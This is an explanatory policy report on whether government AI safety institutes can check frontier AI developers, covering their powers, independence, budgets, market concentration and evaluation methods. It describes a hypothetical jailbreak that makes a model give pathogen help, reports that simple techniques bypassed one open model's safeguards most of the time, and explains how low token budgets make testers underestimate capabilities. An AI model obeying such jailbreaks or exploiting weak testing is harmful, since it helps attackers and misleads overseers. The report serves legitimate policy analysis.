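# Can government AI safety bodies counterweigh the companies that control frontier AI?

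## What government AI safety bodies do and what a counterweight requires

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable at a given time. The developers that train these models include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety bodies, which are small expert organisations that examine frontier models for serious risks, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Their powers vary widely. Most can test a model and give advice, but very few can order a developer to do anything.

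The set of models that count as frontier AI changes over time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) cites the definition that governments adopted at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of thumb that counts any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Both definitions compare a model with the best current ones, so an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier AI as others improve.

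### From Bletchley to "super intelligence"

Britain moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renaming it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 2 November, at the end of the Bletchley summit, the government relaunched the team as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). This put it "on a permanent footing", in the words of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three institutes a "first wave" with a common design: technical staff inside government, a brief limited to the safety of advanced models, and no regulatory powers. They think the lack of powers was partly an advantage, because it spared the institutes a good deal of procedure and political friction.

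The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both regulates the AI market under the EU's AI Act and evaluates models. It opened in early 2024. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose members described themselves as "technical organisations".

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Yet the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias, although the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) had put biased outputs among the first things to test.

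In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents as "pro-innovation". The network followed in December 2025. As the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the American office changed its name again, to CAISSI. Its mandate, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets it out, matches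 the one from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" where "AI" had stood. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the office.)

### Research, testing, standards and regulation

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to help make a pathogen. Research might produce a new way to bypass such refusals, or to make them harder to bypass. Testing applies known methods to one model to find, for example, that the refusals fail in four attempts out of ten. Standard-setting turns such experience into general guidance on how to run the test or how strong a safeguard should be. Regulation legally obliges the developer to meet a requirement or face a penalty.

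People confuse these jobs because one body often does several of them, and because testing looks like inspection. But a food inspector can close a restaurant's kitchen, while AISI has no comparable power over the systems it tests. Its 2023 founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions.

The word "standards" is misleading in a similar way, because the standards CAISI helps industry develop are voluntary. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the international network's first guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's full abilities. Evaluators don't have to follow it. The institute Lutnick was reforming in 2025 had no power to limit anyone, although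 he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

On the accounts that the AI Security Institute and NIST give of themselves, and on Araujo and colleagues' 2024 survey of Japan and the EU, the bodies divide the jobs like this:

| Body | Research | Testing | Standard-setting | Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI (Britain) | Yes, in-house and through grants | Yes, before and after release | Shares tools and guidance | No |
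| CAISSI (United States) | Yes, mainly on evaluation methods | Yes, under voluntary agreements | Voluntary standards and guidelines | No |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | No research and development of its own | Studies methods | Yes | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Not a main activity | Yes | Codes of practice | Yes |

### What makes a body a counterweight

A counterweight is a body that can change what a developer does when the developer would prefer otherwise. That last condition is the hard one to meet. Developers do not want their models to help terrorists, so a tester who shows them a hole in a safeguard will often get it closed. This makes the public safer, but the developer has taken free expert advice rather than been overruled. AISI's description of its own work mostly fits this advisory role. It says its close collaborations with companies enable it to "support their safety-related decisions".

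Outsiders can rarely tell what a company would have chosen on its own. A developer that delays a launch after a government test may say, perhaps correctly, that it would have delayed anyway. Better evidence of a safety body's influence comes from cases where a company did what the body wanted and lost something as a result, such as a month's lead over a rival.

A safety body needs four things to act as a counterweight, and the easiest way to see why is to imagine removing each in turn.

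Without **access**, the body knows only what any customer knows. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a developer's tests, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. The timing of access matters as much as its depth, because a body that first sees a model on launch day cannot prevent harm that day. If the release is open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, nobody can recall it. Partial access is also a problem, because developers typically grant it through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. In Britain, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to share a model before release.

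A body with full access to a model but no **expertise** risks giving false reassurance. AISI warned in its founding paper of an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. An unskilled tester may fail to elicit a dangerous ability and record it as absent, and the developer can then cite the government's clean result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats the gap as already present, partly because models now complete cyber-security tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience. That seems too strong for cyber-security, where checking that an attack worked takes less skill than devising it. It is more plausible for biology, where confirming a model's advice may require a laboratory.

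Developers can ignore a safety body that lacks **authority**, even when it is right. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, notes that the first-wave institutes cannot compel a pause in deployment or impose sanctions. The AI policy publication Transformer made the same complaint about the American office in mid-2026, arguing in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to it. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view of their own country in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of a power to stop. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had already tabled a clause in October that would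 let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

Without **independence**, a safety body may see a flaw, understand it and have the power to act, but still do nothing. Either the company or the government can cause this, so Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free from both commercial and political influence.

The conditions overlap, since a legal power to demand a model also gives a body access to it, and money buys expertise up to a point. Authority is the condition a body can most easily borrow from others.

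### Influence without legal power

The simplest route is publication. When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Transformer reports that recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. Customers and journalists read these cards, but the developers write them, which limits how much a tester can use them to embarrass a developer.

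A safety body can also inform agencies that do have powers. A developer may give little weight to a research institute's warning that its model helps intruders break into banks, but more to the same warning from a regulator that can restrict how banks use the model. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other parts of government in this way. But being part of a department with powers doesn't guarantee influence. Transformer judged that CAISI's evaluations had little effect when its parent, the Commerce Department, restricted two Anthropic models in 2026.

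Buyers and insurers offer a third route, though most of it is still only proposed. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluation at the procurement stage. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that AISI help set requirements for the firms that check AI systems in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify those firms. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write auditing into their contracts and to require developers selling to them to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer holding a bad test result can raise the premium or refuse cover, which puts pressure on the developer without a government order.

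An AI safety body could also threaten to disclose the flaws it finds. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the vendor and set a date on which they will publish it. The threat is weaker for an AI safety body because a developer under a voluntary agreement can respond by ending access, and because the details of a broken safeguard would help attackers. The body would have to announce that a weakness exists, keep the method secret and ask the public to trust its finding.

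The prospect of legislation underlies all of these. Araujo and colleagues think that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies expected stronger enforcement if they refused. If they are right, voluntary access becomes less secure as legislation becomes less likely, and it is least secure when ministers have promised not to legislate.

### Capture and political control

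Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees. It can happen without bribery. A body that relies on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to word this year's report gently, and its staff may come from the company or hope to work there. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. AISI would have struggled to find that expertise elsewhere. Governments also hope that AI companies will bring economic benefits. When the British government renamed AISI in 2025, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to help grow the economy. All of this could put pressure on AISI to soften its findings, but none of it shows that anyone has done so.

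*Signals in the Noise* also raises the concern that a comfortable working relationship reduces the willingness to enforce rules more strictly. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. Araujo and colleagues suggest leaving regulation to other agencies, so that safety bodies don't have to punish the developers whose cooperation they need. They also see a case for combining the roles, since an agency with both the experts and the powers could write technically sounder rules. A separate regulator has to rely on second-hand knowledge, but developers may be more guarded with a combined agency and deal with it through lawyers rather than engineers.

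The opposite danger is political control, and existing safety bodies are vulnerable to it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, argues that an oversight body needs independence both from vendors and from the parts of government that have staked political capital on AI's productivity gains. AISI exists by ministerial decision, without a statute, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in its mandate within 15 months. Transformer reports that the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. CAISI's mandate also includes a task that is odd for a neutral tester, which is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

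Elected ministers can legitimately choose what a public body studies. If Kyle wanted more work on fraud and less on bias, voters could judge him for it. Politicians do damage when they dictate the body's findings or decide whether the public hears about them. A statute with a fixed remit and a duty to publish would make this interference harder.

### One finding, two bodies

Suppose a government tester finds, seven days before a planned release, a passage of text that makes a new model stop refusing and give usable help with a pathogen in most attempts. Colleagues reproduce the result the next day and call the developer, whose engineers confirm it. The engineers can build a filter for that exact passage in a day, but they need three weeks to retrain the model so that variants fail too, and a rival launches in ten days.

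If the developer chooses the three weeks, the body's powers make no difference. Suppose that it prefers the filter.

A body that can only advise has to persuade the developer. It can show that variants get past the filter, brief national security officials, and ask for a frank paragraph in the system card. One of those officials may call the chief executive, which may work. If it doesn't, the developer releases the model on schedule. The testers try again after release, find a working variant within hours, and must decide whether to say so publicly, knowing that the developer doesn't have to send them its next model.

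Where the body can block release, the developer knows from the first phone call that launching with the filter alone may be illegal, and it may well start retraining without waiting for an order. Judging the body only by the orders it has issued would miss this effect. If the developer resists, the body has to show within days that the flaw meets a legal threshold written before the model existed, with evidence that will hold up in court. It also has to judge whether the repair works, which takes as much skill as finding the flaw. Meanwhile, its minister may be hearing that the delay will let a foreign competitor take the market. The body may also be wrong. If the "usable help" turns out to be in any textbook, it will have delayed a company by three weeks for no reason, and its next order will be harder to defend.

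Blocking a model's release does not stop the developer's own staff from using it, and they may already be doing so. This is why Brundage and colleagues want audits to include internal deployment, and why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists it as a separate gap. A power to block releases could also backfire if the body had no power to demand access, because a developer that feared a veto would have good reason to hand the model over on the last possible day or withhold it altogether.

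## Why frontier AI is held by a few companies

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI. The industry analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, counted four as of October 2026, when Meta's Muse Wonder model joined those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier. Having so few companies makes them easier for a safety body to watch, but each is rich, and a government that falls out with one has few others to turn to.

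### The cost of reaching the frontier

Training a model is a fixed cost, so the developer pays the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Answering each customer's questions afterwards costs comparatively little. A developer with many customers can therefore spread the cost of training across them and charge less than a smaller rival whose model is just as good. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that this pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected much stronger competition among less capable models.

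According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run cost under a million dollars a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions today, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is roughly a doubling every year. The amount of computation has grown faster, by a factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010 for notable models, according to Our World in Data. Its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The seven largest models on its list all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be missing from the seven only because about half of notable models, including many of the newest, have no computation figure.

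Developers also use compute before the final training run, on small experiments, on generating synthetic data and on training models that they never release, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Their total compute bills are therefore far larger than the price of any one run. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that money goes on serving customers, so it isn't all a fixed cost.

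### Chips, landlords and researchers

A newcomer to the frontier needs more than money, because chips are scarce and a few buyers take a large share of them. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. The chips also need buildings and electricity. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, but demand has grown faster. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026.

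Most developers can't build all this themselves, so they rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and that OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030. Google both rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it. xAI, another AI developer, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year.

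These ties get an established developer chips that a start-up would have to wait for, and they give its cloud provider an interest in keeping it in business. A newcomer can sign such a deal too, but it has to persuade a cloud company to commit billions of dollars' worth of hardware to an unproven team rather than to OpenAI.

The team is also hard to assemble. Few people have trained a model at this scale, and they could only have learned how at a company with enough chips. When Meta decided to catch up in late 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI's account suggests that access to chips helps companies recruit researchers. Public bodies and most private companies can't match Meta's offer.

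### How one model pays for the next

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which AI companies spend the revenue from one model on compute to build a better one, which then brings in more revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic tripled their combined revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025. From the start of 2026 to August, it grew by another 3.5 times, to an annual rate of about $105 billion.

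Users also supply data. Where its terms allow, a developer can use millions of conversations to find the tasks its model fails at and to train the next model. It is hard to say how much this data matters. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot*, Meta, Google and OpenAI had the most users in the first quarter of 2026, but Anthropic had the most revenue, with more than three times as much per user as its closest competitor. This suggests that the number of users alone does not decide which company leads. Long programming sessions may teach a developer more than a much larger number of simple requests, such as those for recipes.

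The newest feedback loop is AI that speeds up its developer's own research. A model that writes code and runs experiments lets the same staff try more ideas, and the developer can use its best model in-house for months before any rival can buy access to it. In principle, this could make a small lead permanent. Developers are paying for this use of AI, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising sharply. But on most measures the followers aren't falling further behind, which suggests the loop isn't yet strong enough for the leader to pull away.

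### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show how costs limit the number of developers. Suppose that all frontier developers together earn $60 billion a year in gross profit, which is what remains of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Suppose also that staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year in research and training, however many customers it has. Then at most six can survive:

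$60 billion ÷ $10 billion = 6

Now let the market boom, so that total gross profit doubles to $120 billion, while the cost of staying at the frontier triples to $30 billion:

$120 billion ÷ $30 billion = 4

Two developers have to leave a market that has just doubled in size. What counts is whether fixed costs grow faster than profits.

Six and four are upper limits, because they assume that the survivors split the profits equally. If the leader in the first case took half of the $60 billion, the other half would support only three more developers, making four in all. Price wars would reduce the number further. But a developer can operate at a loss for years if it has other money to draw on. Google and Meta have their advertising profits, and investors are covering the losses at Anthropic and OpenAI, which together burn through more than $30 billion a year, according to The Decoder.

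Recent growth doesn't match the gloomier calculation. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while their combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in under eight months of 2026. If revenue growth slows before spending growth does, that calculation will look more realistic.

### Measuring concentration

How concentrated the industry looks depends on what one counts.

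| Measure | Companies | Share | Period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI computing power owned | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power used | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta | Probably under half | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power used | OpenAI and Anthropic | About 15–20% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
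| Global revenue from language models | Anthropic and OpenAI | 60% | First quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Generative AI revenue | Anthropic and OpenAI | A little over half | August 2026 | You and Bye |
| Revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups | Anthropic and OpenAI | 89% | 2026 | The Decoder |

The most striking figure, 89%, is the least useful because it leaves out Google, Meta and every other established company. The two broader revenue shares roughly agree and are better guides to the market.

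The compute figures convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on its peak speed. Real performance varies with the task, and Epoch AI's data on owners doesn't cover every chip in the world. Even so, the five owners' share has clearly risen since early 2024, when it was 63%. These companies rent much of their hardware to other companies to run software, or use it to choose which advertisements people see, so the leading developers use much less computing power than the owners hold.

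The developers' share of the world's AI compute could rise fast. Epoch AI gives a deliberately naive example in which the top two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, giving them about 80% within five years. Well before then, they would struggle to keep growing faster than the chip industry.

Frontier AI is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most governments that worry about frontier AI would therefore be trying to regulate companies whose staff and machines are mainly in another country.

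### Rivals, falling prices and open-weight followers

There is a good case that this overstates the danger of monopoly. At least four developers are at the frontier and the lead changes hands, so the natural monopoly Korinek and Vipra describe hasn't arrived. Anthropic had about $1 billion in annualised revenue at the start of 2025 and had overtaken OpenAI by the summer of 2026. Meta bought its way back into contention in about a year. But Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, and Meta had its own money, so neither case is much evidence that a newcomer could catch up without a very large company's backing. Patience also points out that Meta makes no money directly from Muse Wonder and has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it through.

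Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. A monopolist would have kept more of that saving. But these prices are for abilities that were impressive a year or two ago, and a customer who needs the best model available today has far fewer sellers to choose from.

Open-weight models create much of the pressure on prices. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. Patience argues that open models don't need to win market share to limit what everyone else can charge.

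Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models as the time since the public release of the first closed model that matched the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method and found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The gap had been 64 days when the weights came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In four months, the frontier advances about as much as it did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

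For a safety body, the gap in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open models 4 to 7 months behind in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks, and one nearly seven months older on the network. A full run on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed model.

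That narrowing may not have lasted. AISI warned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Later in July, the British and American testing offices examined Kimi K3, then the newest open contender, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, the leading models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was then 6 to 7 months behind on a different cyber index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two measures aren't directly comparable,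 but together they suggest a lag of around half a year and no steady trend.

Many developers are a few months behind the frontier and few are at it, most likely because following is much cheaper than leading. Epoch AI notes that when most of the spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Followers therefore limit what the leaders can earn from older models, but they don't threaten the leaders' position at the frontier. Even this competition isn't guaranteed, because the strongest followers are Chinese and depend on China's rules on releasing models.

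### Market power and control over dangerous capability

Market power is the ability to charge high prices because customers lack alternatives. Competition authorities exist to deal with it, and frontier AI looks moderately competitive. Control over dangerous capability is the power to decide who may use a model that can, for example, break into a bank, and who is told what it has found. A company can have this control without market power. If ten developers each had such a model and competed fiercely on price, none would have much market power, but the world would depend on ten private decisions about safeguards instead of four.

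Developers already make these decisions. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated cyber-attacks from start to finish without help. It limited access to defenders it chose, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said at the start of September 2026 that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber-security, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. Both decisions look responsible, but in each case the company set the threshold, judged whether its model had crossed it and picked the people it trusted.

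Such control doesn't last long. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Epoch AI ran its own test, and Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

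The usual remedies for market power can make the safety problem worse. Forcing the leading developers to share their models, or paying for more open-weight releases, would lower prices but also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. With open weights, that access would be permanent. A safety body, however, may come to prefer a concentrated industry, because a few large developers are easier to supervise than many small ones.

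### What private control of unreleased models means

Every measure of the frontier above is based on public releases, but developers have better models in-house before they release them. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, which outsiders have no way to check. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, two months before Fable 5.1's release, Kimi's real lag in December was about five months instead of three.

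A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 showed what it can mean for a few companies to hold frontier AI. The companies announced that researchers at each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

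The companies say they promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are moving their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the public heard about all this at the end of a week in which conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

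The companies had good reason to tell a government first and keep the details quiet, because publishing the method would have helped attackers before banks and hospitals could change their systems. Anthropic has been open when it judged the risk to be low. In July it published two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes them as substantial advances that didn't affect any system in use.

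Even so, two companies knew something important to every government and bank, and for a time they alone decided who else would know. They are withholding the dates, so outsiders can't tell whether "promptly" meant two days or two months. They mention telling only the US government, so other governments may have had to rely on Washington to pass the news on. The statement mentions no legal duty to report, and a less careful developer could have kept the discovery to itself or sold it.

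The companies' control over this knowledge was also weaker than it looked. Two teams independently found weaknesses within months of each other, and they warn that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. A third team may already have found the same weaknesses without disclosing them.

Pre-deployment testing would have done little here. A tester who receives a model shortly before launch can ask for a safeguard that stops customers from using it to attack cryptography, but by then the developer already has whatever its own researchers have discovered with the model.

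## Budgets, computing power and staff compared

The public bodies that test frontier models are much smaller than the companies that build them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, a third of it borrowed from another government fund, according to the Washington think tank IFP. Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the American office. Australia announced an institute in November 2025 and gave it A$30 million over four years. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues for up to A$100 million a year.

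When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but that number includes lawyers, economists and administrators.

The best figures for a developer come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) draw on it. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

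| Organisation | Money for a year or less | Multi-year or one-off sums | Staff | Compute | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI (Britain) | £66 million a year (June 2026) | £120 million extra (announced October 2026) | Over 100 technical (October 2026) | Priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion (June 2026) | £65,000–£145,000 for most technical offers (September 2026) |
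| CAISSI (United States) | About $15 million (financial year 2026) | – | Under a third of AISI's (July 2026) | – | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale in Washington (2025) |
| AI Office (EU) | – | – | Over 140 planned, in all roles (2024) | – | – |
| AI Safety Institute (Australia) | A$7.5 million a year on average | A$30 million over four years (2026) | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion revenue (first half of 2026) | $630 billion of infrastructure contracts (October 2026) | About 5,300 in all roles (30 September 2026) | Almost $10 billion spent (third quarter of 2026) | Average staff cost of about $1.2 million a year (first half of 2026) |
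| OpenAI | $10 billion revenue (third quarter of 2026) | – | – | – | – |

AISI is about to receive an extra £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives as a single sum. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year to AISI's budget. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported a total of more than £700 million for AI, but that covers help for British technology firms as well as safety, and AISI gets only about a sixth of it.

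The developers' largest figures also cover several years, so they can't be compared directly with AISI's £66 million a year. Tully puts Anthropic's infrastructure contracts at $630 billion and says the company can't cancel 70% of them by value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

CAISSI looks especially poorly funded for the size of its country. IFP calculates that the office would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does. IFP estimates that the office needs $84 million. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

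### One day of OpenAI's revenue

The third quarter has 92 days, so OpenAI's reported revenue works out at:

$10 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $109 million a day

AISI's yearly budget has to be in dollars too. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, which is about $1.34 to the pound:

£66 million × 1.34 ≈ $88 million a year

OpenAI takes in more money in a day than AISI gets in a year, but this comparison is a poor guide to whether AISI can do its job.

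Revenue isn't spare money, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. More importantly, checking a model costs far less than building one. OpenAI pays for failed experiments, training runs and the chips needed to serve hundreds of millions of people, while AISI investigates a limited set of questions about a finished model. A fairer comparison would be with what OpenAI spends on testing its own models for dangerous abilities, but developers rarely publish that figure.

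Small inspectorates have taken on rich industries before. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the country began inspecting its factories in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills, and called that start "insufficient to the scale of the challenge".

A single test can be cheap. A run on AISI's simulated company network cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, using 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The same run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

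### When a cheap test gives the wrong answer

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, which keeps costs down and makes results comparable. For a long time this did little harm, because models got stuck early and extra tokens were wasted. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute published evidence, from work with the security company Irregular, that recent models could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times larger.

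The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, measured how much a low token budget understates a model's ability. The researchers raised each model's budget step by step and recorded how its score changed on tests of cyber-security, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare. If a model's score was still rising when the budget ran out, the score was only a lower limit on its ability.

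Scores on the cyber tasks kept rising with more tokens. About 8% of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million. The researchers also estimated each model's "80% time horizon", which is how long a task can take a skilled human and still be completed by the model four times out of five. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, it was 14 hours, or nearly two working days, so a minister who saw only the first figure would underestimate what the models could do.

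A low token cap also makes models' progress look slower than it is. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the upward trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher token budget.

The reason seems to be that long tasks need more tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in line with the time a human would take. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the most worrying ones. No model finished the 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

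This finding may not carry over to biology, because extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On the healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. The link with human working time is also based only on cyber and software tasks.

However, the finding affects one of the AI Security Institute's own results. When the institute compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks in July, it gave each model five attempts per task and capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. If the stronger closed models would have gained more from a higher cap, open-weight models may lag further behind than the 4 to 7 months the institute reported.

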